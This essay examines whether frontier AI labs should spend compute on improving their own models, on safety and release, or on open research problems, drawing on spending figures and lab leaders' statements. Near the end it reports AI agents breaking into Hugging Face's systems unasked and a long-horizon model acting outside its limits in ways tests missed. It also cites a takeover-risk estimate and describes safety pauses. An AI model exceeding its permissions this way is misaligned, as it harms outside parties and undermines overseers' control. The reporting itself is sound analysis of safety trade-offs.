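# Why AI labs might prefer improving their own models to applying them to open research problems

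## What a frontier lab has to divide between its models and outside problems

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Their models can now do useful work on open problems, which are questions that specialists in fields outside AI development, such as mathematics or biology, have posed but not yet answered. A lab can therefore use its computing power ("compute") and its staff's time to make its models better, to make them safe and release them, or to work on open problems itself with the models. Lab leaders, researchers and critics disagree about which of these should come first.

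Suppose a lab has just finished training a model stronger than anything it sells, and has computing power equal to one million H100s for the next month. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. One million is realistic. Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimated that Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and OpenAI about 1.7 million, with wide margins of error on both.

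The lab cannot easily get more chips within the month, so chips given to one use must be taken from another. Compute is Anthropic's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The company buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays a higher unit price for short-term supply when demand exceeds that capacity. These purchasing details come from the prospectus, or S-1, that Anthropic filed before offering shares to the public, and from Tom's Hardware's analysis of it, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

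### Four uses for the same chips

Training and experiments usually take the largest share of a lab's compute. Before the final training run, which produces the model that customers see, researchers run experiments at several scales, generate synthetic data (material that one model writes for another to learn from), and train models that the company never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put the final runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. For Z.ai and MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public, the figures were 12.3% and 22.6%. Experiments make up a smaller share of the computation performed than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while jobs wait or fail.

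Safety testing is the second use. Before a release, staff run the model through large sets of trial tasks to find out whether it would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system, and whether it follows its instructions when it works alone. If they find a fault, they train the model further and test it again. Testing takes weeks as well as chips, and customers don't pay for the model until it is released.

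The lab also needs chips to serve customers, since every answer a model gives takes computation. Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute.

That leaves direct application, in which the lab itself runs its models on an open problem and either publishes the result or keeps it private. A hard problem may require many long attempts in parallel, followed by more runs in which the model checks them for mistakes.

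Research compute is the computing power used for experiments and training. Inference compute is the power used to run a trained model, either for customers or for the lab's own work, and it includes direct application and most safety testing. The two overlap in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the training process strengthens whatever worked. Much of that computation is inference. Accounting categories also divide compute differently. Anthropic's cost of revenue covers running Claude for paying customers, while Tom's Hardware places the company's internal use of Claude under research and development. A month of computing on a mathematical conjecture would probably appear in the accounts alongside the training runs.

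A lab can also contribute to open problems through indirect application, in which it releases a model and outside researchers use it on problems they choose. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave an example in the Core Memory podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). A physicist friend of his had found OpenAI's models cute but not very useful. A few days after the launch of GPT-5 Pro, Chen dared him to try something ambitious. The friend gave the model his latest paper, and after 30 minutes, in Chen's telling, it "just got it". The story is secondhand and comes from an executive of the company that sells the model, so it is weak evidence of what GPT-5 Pro could do in physics, but it does illustrate the division of labour. The physicist chose the problem, and he could judge the answer because the paper was his own. In direct application, the lab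 has to choose the problem and judge the answer itself, and it also pays for the chips.

Outsiders do have some chips. Epoch AI estimated that the leading labs together were probably using less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But in the example, outsiders don't have the model. Until the lab releases it or gives them private access, only the lab can apply it to anyone's problem.

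### What a month of chips is worth

The opportunity cost of a choice like this is the value of the best alternative use of the same resources. Suppose the lab gives 1% of its fleet, or 10,000 chips, to an open problem for 30 days. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assumed for processors of this class, $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the bill would be $11 million to $22 million.

If paying customers are waiting, the lab gives up more than that. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue and spent about $2.4 billion on serving paying customers, a ratio of nearly seven to one. At that ratio, the same chips would have brought in between $75 million and $150 million in sales. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the next customer is likely to bring in less than the average one, and partner fees and marketing also come out of the revenue. The opportunity cost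 is close to zero for chips that would otherwise sit idle between experiments.

The choice is harder when the chips would otherwise be used for the lab's own research. The lab then gives up experiments that might have improved its next model, which have no market price. Much of the disagreement about applying models directly to outside problems is over how much those experiments are worth.

### How labs split their compute

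For some time the best-documented case was OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI used figures that OpenAI had shown investors and journalists later reported: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute, with that last cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and therefore counted research compute as $2 billion, which brought its estimate of total research and development spending to about $5 billion. The investor documents dated from September 2024, so they included a projection for the last quarter. They presumably also left out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

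OpenAI's bill then grew to $16.3 billion in 2025 (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026), and the split moved to roughly half and half. Epoch AI's 2025 figures for Anthropic come from press reports of the company's late projections. The most recent breakdown, which Tom's Hardware estimated from Anthropic's S-1, covers the first six months of 2026.

| Lab and period | Total compute | Research, training and internal use | Serving customers | Estimate by |
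|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | roughly half | roughly half | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | at least $5.93 billion | at most $2.38 billion | Tom's Hardware |

The remainder in the last row, up to $640 million, covered free access to Claude. At most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending served paying customers, and at least 66% went to research, training and internal use. The customers' share had been as high as 44% a year earlier, and it fell even though revenue grew fourteenfold.

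That choice is striking because Anthropic has more demand than it can meet. Anthropic describes its compute as a single resource shared across all workloads, so in principle it could have moved chips from research to customers and sold more. It may not be able to move the chips that cloud companies run to serve Claude, but Epoch AI estimated that these made up only about a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Anthropic's managers apparently valued the extra research and internal work more than a good deal of immediate revenue.

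Nobody outside the company can tell how much of that work is direct application. Neither Epoch AI nor Tom's Hardware reports a separate figure for it or for safety testing, and Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split. The published totals would look the same whether direct application took a thousandth of the research share or a twentieth.

The split may also have shifted since June. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the previous two quarters together, as Josh You of Epoch AI reported in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI seems to be planning a large research share for years to come. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI internally projects spending $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, with nearly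 $440 billion, or about two thirds, going to training.

With growth on this scale, a project of fixed size takes a smaller share of a lab's resources each year, which ought to make direct application easier to afford. But the labs have also promised the money in advance. Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases in November 2026, with $70.7 billion of it due within the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). A company with bills that large has a strong reason to prefer uses of compute that bring in revenue now or that it expects to do so later.

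### How a project wins compute

Chen said in the same December 2025 interview that every one to two months he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. They tell the research organisation's roughly 500 people the priorities directly, and also signal those priorities by how they allocate chips. Meanwhile, researchers lobby hard and, Chen said, get creative about backroom deals for chips.

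Chen ranks projects with OpenAI's core roadmap in mind. He puts exploratory research, the search for the next method that will change how everyone builds models, ahead of matching a rival's benchmark scores. He said that exploration takes more compute than training the final model, which fits what Denain and Wu found from outside the company. His main example is OpenAI's bet, made more than two years before the interview, on getting language models to reason through a problem before answering. The bet was unpopular because existing methods were working well and few people saw a need for another. He said the hardest decisions involve telling a team that OpenAI cannot fund its project right now. He puts results that advance the research programme first and says other things have to be "clearly number two".

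An open problem in mathematics might not do well in this ranking. A team could argue that the attempt would teach OpenAI something about its models. The company did something somewhat similar when it tracked its models' scores in coding contests while developing their reasoning. A team that argued only that mathematicians want the answer would have a weaker case by Chen's criterion. Still, this is one executive's description of one lab, and such a general rule leaves its managers plenty of room for exceptions.

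### What else runs short

Chips are the easiest input to count, and they may not be the one that limits a given project. If each of OpenAI's 500 researchers worked on a single project, the 300 projects would have fewer than two people each. Experienced people are hard to replace. Chen said that Meta had approached half of the staff who report directly to him, all of whom declined, and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had hand-delivered soup to people he wanted to hire. (Chen has since delivered soup to Meta's people.)

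Staff cost much less than compute. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's expenses in 2025 totaled $9.7 billion, of which about $2.9 billion went to salaries and everything else besides compute. But a lab can rent more chips if it pays enough and waits, while it has no comparable way to hire another researcher who knows both how its models work and what counts as progress in number theory.

Somebody also has to check the results. A model can produce a hundred candidate proofs overnight, and most or all of them may be wrong in ways that only a specialist would notice. Writing proofs in a formal language such as Lean helps because software can then check every step, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem as mathematicians meant it. In biology, the check may be an experiment that takes months.

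A lab's leaders also have limited attention. If Chen and Pachocki together spent an hour on each of the 300 projects, a single round of ranking would take seven and a half working weeks, about as long as the gap between rounds. Every new project leaves them less time for the rest. A mathematics project that needs few chips can therefore still take up a lot of staff time, if it takes a senior researcher away from the next model for a month and gives the managers one more project to follow.

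### Three answers

People give three answers to how the lab should use its month of chips. The first is to develop its next model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's core business plan as a version of this called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work that produces better AI systems. The second is to make the finished model safe and get it to users, and accept slower gains in capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in September 2026, as Observer reported. The third is to run the model on open problems now, without waiting for a better one.

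## The case for improving the general model first

The argument for improving the general model first is that a better model helps with every problem people give it, while solving one problem usually helps only with that problem. On this view, a lab should improve the model until it can solve many problems cheaply, and then apply it to them.

Whether a lab saves money by improving its general model first depends on how many problems it wants to solve. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an open problem takes $15 million of computing with today's model, about the price of using 10,000 chips for a month. Suppose also that $3 billion of research would produce a model that solves the same problem for $1.5 million. A lab with ten problems should start now and pay $150 million, because building the better model first would raise the total to just over $3 billion. With a thousand problems, the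 lab should build the better model first, which would reduce the total from $15 billion to $4.5 billion. The two routes cost the same at about 222 problems.

In practice the case for improving the model is stronger than the example suggests, because customers help pay for the improvements and today's model can't solve some problems however much a lab spends. But the example leaves out time. An answer now may be worth more than the same answer in three years, and whether to wait depends on how fast models improve.

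### Good, Hassabis and Sutton

The British mathematician I. J. Good made an early version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965, passage reprinted by Gizmodo). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

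If Good is right that a single machine will do all the later inventing, then spending a research budget on anything else only brings results sooner than the machine would. Suppose the machine arrives in year ten and immediately finds a cure for some disease. A team that finds the cure in year five has given the world five extra years of it. That may matter a great deal to patients, but it is much less than the team could have claimed if no machine were coming.

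Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and now runs Google DeepMind, made this idea his business plan. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, he recalls confusing investors by telling them that step one was to solve intelligence and step two was to use it to solve everything else. By "solve intelligence" he meant building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and by "everything else" he meant the big questions in science. He couldn't tackle all of those in one lifetime, so he decided to build a tool to help the best scientists in every field. The thousand-problem list rests on the same reasoning. After DeepMind had joined Google, IBTimes UK reported him repeating the formula and comparing the company to the Apollo programme.

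Hassabis began step two before he had finished step one. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul, using strategies that nobody had found in more than two thousand years of play. Hassabis had been waiting for an AI system to come up with something new. By his account, DeepMind started AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, as soon as the team got home.

Talking to a Google colleague in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he also argues that solving some problems opens whole new branches of research. He compares these problems to root nodes in a tree of knowledge. Protein structure was one, and he looks for others in fusion, materials and fundamental mathematics. He wants problems that suit AI, with a huge space of possible answers, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear measure of success. In the invented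 example, one such problem could be worth more than the rest of the list combined, so a lab that could recognise it in advance would have good reason to start on it early.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Most chess researchers had tried to use their understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

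Sutton argues that building human knowledge into an AI system always helps in the short term and pleases the researcher, but the gains eventually level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold up further progress. Meanwhile computation keeps getting cheaper, and researchers who rely on search and learning overtake the specialists. He thinks the two approaches could coexist in principle but rarely do, because "time spent on one is time not spent on the other". He wants AI agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

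His essay compares ways of building AI systems and does not discuss whether a lab should work on number theory. Its argument weighs against spending a year writing a special program for one conjecture. It applies much less to giving the conjecture to the lab's existing general model, since nobody then has to build any number theory into the system. Hand-made tools and instructions for one problem fall somewhere in between.

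### How OpenAI protects its main bet

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI gave a recent version of the argument in a spring 2026 podcast interview, which The Transcript Desk published as *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. The interviewer asked how OpenAI divides its computing power among the two main stages of training and experiments outside both. Pachocki said the company explicitly budgets a large share of its computing power for the most scalable methods, which it believes do most to raise its models' general intelligence.

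He granted that this is not always the most efficient allocation, because OpenAI could use the same chips to speed up many smaller projects slightly. But a lab that does so can easily spread its resources too thin and fail at what matters most. When he and his colleagues set priorities, they ask whether they understand a method, whether it will scale, and whether they can build on it later.

A proof of one conjecture looks like a one-off by that test, unless the attempt also yields a method that OpenAI can reuse. But Pachocki was comparing AI research projects and did not mention turning down an outside problem. His rule suggests how OpenAI would treat such a problem, but it is weaker evidence than a record of a decision.

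Setting aside the main block of compute in advance prevents many small projects from adding up to a long delay. OpenAI's research compute cost about $22 million a day in 2025, so a project that took 10,000 chips for a month would use between half a day's and a full day's worth. If progress were proportional to spending, one such project would delay the next model by a day at most, but a hundred would delay it by 50 to 100 days. A manager who judged the projects one at a time might approve them all, because the advocates of each could truthfully say that it would add no more than a day.

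When chips come free at OpenAI, other work also competes for them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company found early evidence that its new model Astra might have critical capabilities for cyberattacks, and restricted where staff could run it. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but an increase in similar work on other models offset about 85% of that drop. The figures cover only the reinforcement learning workloads OpenAI analysed, but they suggest that work on an open problem would have to compete with other training even for chips that staff could no longer use as planned.

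Pachocki also qualified the claim that a better general model helps with every problem. For a task like weather prediction, a specialised model may be more efficient than a language model. He said that a model doing medical research has to learn about the real world, perhaps by running experiments. Better reasoning alone therefore helps more with proving theorems than with developing drugs.

For years OpenAI had used mathematics to guide its reasoning research, because it could measure progress there easily. By the time of the interview, Pachocki said the company was "very focused" on making its next models useful in the real world. He thought models had become capable enough to change the economy materially, above all in research and the applied sciences, and he felt a lot of urgency about it. He described mostly indirect application, along with heavier use of the models in OpenAI's own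 research, especially on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), even though this seems to be the point at which a lab that had put the general model first should turn to the open problems.

### A mathematician's offer

Shortly before OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, a Stanford mathematics professor emailed Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, to propose working together on hard mathematical problems. Brown replied that OpenAI just had to advance general reasoning, and that the models would eventually be able to help with the professor's problems. He thought this was the most promising way to solve them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better* quotes his account.

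The professor was a little sceptical. Each time OpenAI released a new reasoning model, he emailed Brown again to ask whether it could solve the same problem. Brown sent him the model's output, and the professor told him it was wrong. About a year after the first email, an OpenAI model did very well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, and the professor tried once more. The model still couldn't solve his problem, but this time it recognised that it couldn't, which Brown called a big step.

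One can read the story either way. A year of rapid progress had not produced the answer, and "eventually" could mean any length of time. But nobody knows whether the collaboration would have found it, and during that year the general work improved OpenAI's models at many other tasks. It also meant that each new attempt took almost no effort, since Brown only had to paste in the problem. A program written for that one problem would have needed more work from its programmers each time.

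Brown's reply directly explains why someone at a lab declined to pursue an outside problem, but it is one researcher's recollection of one email. It doesn't show how often labs receive or refuse such offers, or whether they usually give the same reason.

### The automated researcher

OpenAI has since taken the argument further by setting out to build an automated researcher, a system that carries out research projects with little or no human direction. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that he expected to have software that could do the work of a research intern by September 2026, and OpenAI set March 2028 as the target for the full researcher. By March 2026 the company was calling the project its "North Star" for the next few years and refocusing its research on it, according to *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026).

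The case for working on the model first is stronger if the improved model can do AI research. In the invented example, the lab pays $3 billion for one improvement. With the improved model's help, the next improvement may cost less, and the one after that less again. This is the loop in Good's argument, except that it can start before the machine surpasses everyone at everything.

Pachocki distinguishes the intern from the researcher by how long the system can work alone and how specific its instructions must be. An intern can test a particular idea for improving a model. He did not expect a system in 2026 that could follow an instruction as general as improving model capability. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reports that he was already letting AI run experiments that once took him a week of coding, but did not trust it with complex design.

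On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern stage. By an intern it meant a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, some of them large enough to occupy a skilled researcher for several days. Noam Brown had already told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks. (The reporter met him at a conference where young AI PhDs were queueing at OpenAI's booth to talk to its recruiters.)

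According to figures OpenAI published with the announcement, by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of inference compute a day on coding agents, at customer prices. The top tenth each used more than $7,000 a day. Agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. These figures measure how much the researchers use agents, and the company warns that the overall pace of research probably won't increase as much as agent use. As agents take over some tasks, people spend more of their time on the tasks agents can't do, which then limit how fast research can go. A shortage of compute can also slow it.

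The figures on success are more modest. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Those tasks are shorter than the several days in OpenAI's definition of an intern. An AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported newer figures in November. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

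The intern claim is therefore plausible if "under human direction" includes people stepping in. Success rates rose during the year, but the claim does not yet support a forecast that the system will soon run whole projects by itself.

OpenAI has also been cautious about how far to take the loop. It said in its announcement that the benefits of automated research don't necessarily make rapid recursive self-improvement something to pursue, and that it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely. Over the same weekend, Pachocki published a post asking AI companies to slow down voluntarily and calling for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

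It is also unclear what the automated researcher would do first. In March, The Decoder described it as a system meant for mathematics, physics, biology and chemistry as well. In September, OpenAI wrote that the system would work on deep learning and alignment, under human supervision. If OpenAI starts with those fields, the system will first be used to build a better automated researcher, and mathematicians and biologists will again have to wait for its help.

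### When "later" comes

The argument depends on the better model arriving. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). A biologist who postponed a problem in 1966 because of that forecast would have reached retirement with neither the machine nor an answer. Good's mistake shows that a persuasive argument for an intelligence explosion can come with a date that is decades wrong. It is weak evidence about 2028, though, because Good had no working system to measure, while today's labs can watch their models improve from one release to the next.

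A lab can also run out of money on the way. DeepMind began with a couple of million dollars and set out to teach a system to play the Atari game Pong from the pixels on the screen. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that for months the system couldn't win a point, and he wondered whether the company was 10 or even 20 years too early. Then the system won a point, and soon it was winning games. If the money had run out before then, DeepMind would have finished neither step of its plan. Today's frontier labs are much richer, but they have also promised far more money to their suppliers.

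If models keep improving, a lab that puts off research problems in 2026 to build a better model will have the same reason to wait in 2027 and again in 2036. The argument for improving the general model first is therefore incomplete without a rule for when to stop waiting.

Hassabis waited until an AI system produced an idea that was new to human experts before he started on biology. Pachocki told his interviewer that he now watches for much the same thing, whether a model can discover something new, and that OpenAI's internal models had already contributed some minor but impactful ideas. By Hassabis's 2016 standard, OpenAI had little reason left to wait, although small ideas in AI research are a less public test than beating a Go champion.

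A lab could instead give open problems a fixed share of its compute. Pachocki's habit of reserving a block in advance would work as well for a small block as for a large one. One percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2025 would have covered about four to seven projects of the size described above. On the same crude assumption that progress follows spending, diverting it would have set the company's research back by less than four days over the year. The case for improving the model first justifies giving that work a very large share of the compute, but not all of it.

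### What the focus crowds out

Jerry Tworek objects to the focus for a different reason. He joined OpenAI in 2019 and worked on the approach to reasoning that became o1. He has since left because he wants to do risky fundamental research, which he thinks is no longer possible at a company where measures such as user growth take priority. He explained this in an interview with the Core Memory podcast, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* summarises.

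Tworek thinks all the major labs are improving the same technology, the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Competition is so fierce that each company must keep showing strength to hold its users and justify its spending on chips. Fixed teams make it hard to do research across teams. Researchers are paid so much that they avoid risking their jobs and pursue short-term wins. He would rather explore entirely new designs, or continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while people use it.

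Tworek complains that one route to a better general model is crowding out the others. He isn't asking labs to shift spending from models to mathematics. His complaint is a problem for Pachocki's rule, because it's hard to show that a method will scale when nobody has tried it at scale. Sutton's essay favours general methods that use a lot of computation, but a design that nobody has invented yet might use it better than the Transformer does. Tworek once expected that scaling up reinforcement learning would lead straight to AGI, but he has concluded that it won't be enough.

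Pachocki disagrees about what OpenAI neglects. When an interviewer mentioned that people had left the company to pursue continual learning, he said he was a little confused by the movement, because continual learning was exactly what OpenAI was working towards. He thinks language models already learn from the material in their context, and that training makes them better at it. He also said that most of OpenAI's research looked further ahead than its products. In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (Pachocki, Chen and colleagues, 2025), he and Mark Chen had already discussed how they protect fundamental research inside a product company.

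Both sides have a stake in the answer, since Pachocki and Chen are defending their own management and Tworek is explaining his resignation. The best evidence that OpenAI can back a risky idea is its once unpopular bet on reasoning models. Tworek, who worked on those models, doubts that OpenAI would make a similar bet today.

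## The case for putting safety and release first

The case for putting safety and release first rests on two separate arguments. The safety argument is that a lab should not run a model at scale on any task, including mathematics, until its staff have good evidence that the model is safe. The few people who can gather that evidence should do so before they take on other projects. The release argument is that thousands of outside specialists with access to a model will solve more open problems than a lab's own staff can, because the specialists choose the problems and check the answers. Both arguments favor releasing a model that passes its safety tests, but they conflict over one that fails, because withholding it for safety also prevents outside specialists from using it.

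### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with similar faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

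A slowdown only helps if people know what to do with the time, so Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense. The models of that period could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in significant ways, and studying their faults would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do go wrong in ways that matter, and researchers can investigate how. He believes that with an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, researchers could greatly reduce the risk. He would spend the time on alignment, testing, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and "operational excellence", according to the Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

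Researchers have to do safety work before models reach those critical levels. Better models make this work more productive, as they do mathematics, so a lab could again argue for waiting, but it cannot wait indefinitely because models become more dangerous as they become more useful.

Slowing down could also delay medical advances, which matters to Amodei personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a year's slowdown could delay some of those cures by up to a year.

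Amodei argues for slowing the improvement of capabilities. A lab that took his advice would delay training its next model, and it could let mathematicians use the spare chips without contradicting him. His argument therefore counts more against improving the model first than against running today's models on open problems.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had suspended training and evaluation in which its most capable models use tools, and planned to resume once stricter safeguards were ready, according to the Czech site SMARTmania (*OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*, 2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model.

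OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes the company's new rules. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before outsiders get access. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases.

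Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training environments, the simulated settings where a model practises tasks, and was moving about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That is nearly a third of the size of OpenAI's whole research organisation in late 2025. This is the clearest public case of a frontier lab shifting scarce staff towards safety.

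In November Anthropic went further and postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which quotes Amodei, it wanted time to improve the model's alignment and guard against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at spotting misuse.

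He also announced a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. As worded, Anthropic's rule would still let the company use the model for number theory during those two weeks, because it bars only capabilities research, the use that Good and Pachocki would put first.

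Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this absurdly little. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After reading the new proposal, he changed the 50 to 85. He assumes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, which he calls optimistic. At 14 days each, the rule would add 84 days.

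In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself, is less confident of that. In the lectures *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says the chance of an AI takeover is roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks labs should probably slow down now and prepare to slow down more sharply later.

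One company's delay also does little to slow its rivals. Freedom Bunker noted that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. If AI progress worldwide barely changes, the main benefit of Anthropic's six-week delay is a safer Claude, plus whatever safety methods other labs copy. Amodei is relying on other labs to copy those methods, which he calls a "Race to the Top".

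### What outside specialists can do with a released model

Ernest Ryu, a former mathematics professor at UCLA, says he used ChatGPT to solve a 42-year-old open problem about Nesterov's method, a widely used procedure for finding the minimum of a function. He had spent more than 40 hours on the problem without AI and made no progress. With ChatGPT, it took him 12 hours over three evenings. He caught the model's errors and steered it towards ideas that looked promising, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*.

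If OpenAI wanted a thousand results of the same kind, experts working at Ryu's pace would have to spend 12,000 hours guiding the model and checking its work, which is about six years of full-time work for one person. OpenAI could afford to pay for those hours, but it would also need people who knew each of the thousand problems as well as Ryu knew his, and most of them work at universities. If OpenAI releases the model, these experts can put in their own time and pay for their own subscriptions.

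Meta similarly said in autumn 2026 that its model Muse Spark had helped mathematicians write six research papers, which solved five open problems in fields such as probability and differential equations. The mathematicians used the normal chat window with "Thinking Mode" on, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026).

Both accounts come from interested parties. Ryu now works at OpenAI and told his story on the company's podcast, and Meta was describing its own product. The accounts also cover only successes. To judge how productive release is, someone would also have to count the evenings other mathematicians spent with a chatbot without getting a result.

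In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, then unreleased, had solved ten open problems. People then got two models that were already available, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable, to prove one of the ten results in ordinary chat, which gives this argument some independent support. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, calls this an overhang, meaning existing models could already do something nobody had asked of them. He thinks the only obstacle was often asking the right question. If so, more people asking questions should produce more answers. The test was a little too easy, though, because everyone already knew that an AI model could solve the problem and which way the answer went.

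A lab can also ask many questions by itself. OpenAI gave one internal model about 4,000 open problems, and in October it published several hundred families of results before other experts had reviewed them all. But when a specialist like Ryu works on his own problem, much of the checking happens along the way.

The argument supports release to specialists more strongly than release to the public. Ryu and his colleague Sébastien Bubeck warn that only trained mathematicians can use the models productively, and that non-mathematicians who post long AI-written proofs are usually wrong. A lab could therefore get much of the scientific benefit by giving access to a few thousand researchers, with less risk of misuse than in a general release.

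### Proving theorems with a model nobody else can use

A lab may withhold a model because it is not sure the model is safe, but still run it on open problems. The lab then appears to consider the model too risky for customers but safe enough for its own projects.

A lab can consistently withhold a model from the public while using it internally for mathematics. A released model can help a stranger break into a computer system. Inside the lab, where the users are known employees, the worry is mostly about what the model does by itself. Mathematics also needs very little outside access, since the model can work on a cluster with no internet connection and produce text, which software can check if the proof is in Lean. OpenAI's separate reviews for research, internal use and outside use follow the same logic.

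But proving hard theorems takes persistence, and persistence caused problems at OpenAI. In July the company disclosed that it had paused employees' access to a model built for very long tasks, after the model acted outside its limits during restricted internal use in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. This was the same model that OpenAI said had disproved a decades-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) states that the persistence that lets such models solve hard open problems also gives them more opportunities to do something unwanted. Having an untested model work on mathematics for a month is therefore not necessarily low-risk.

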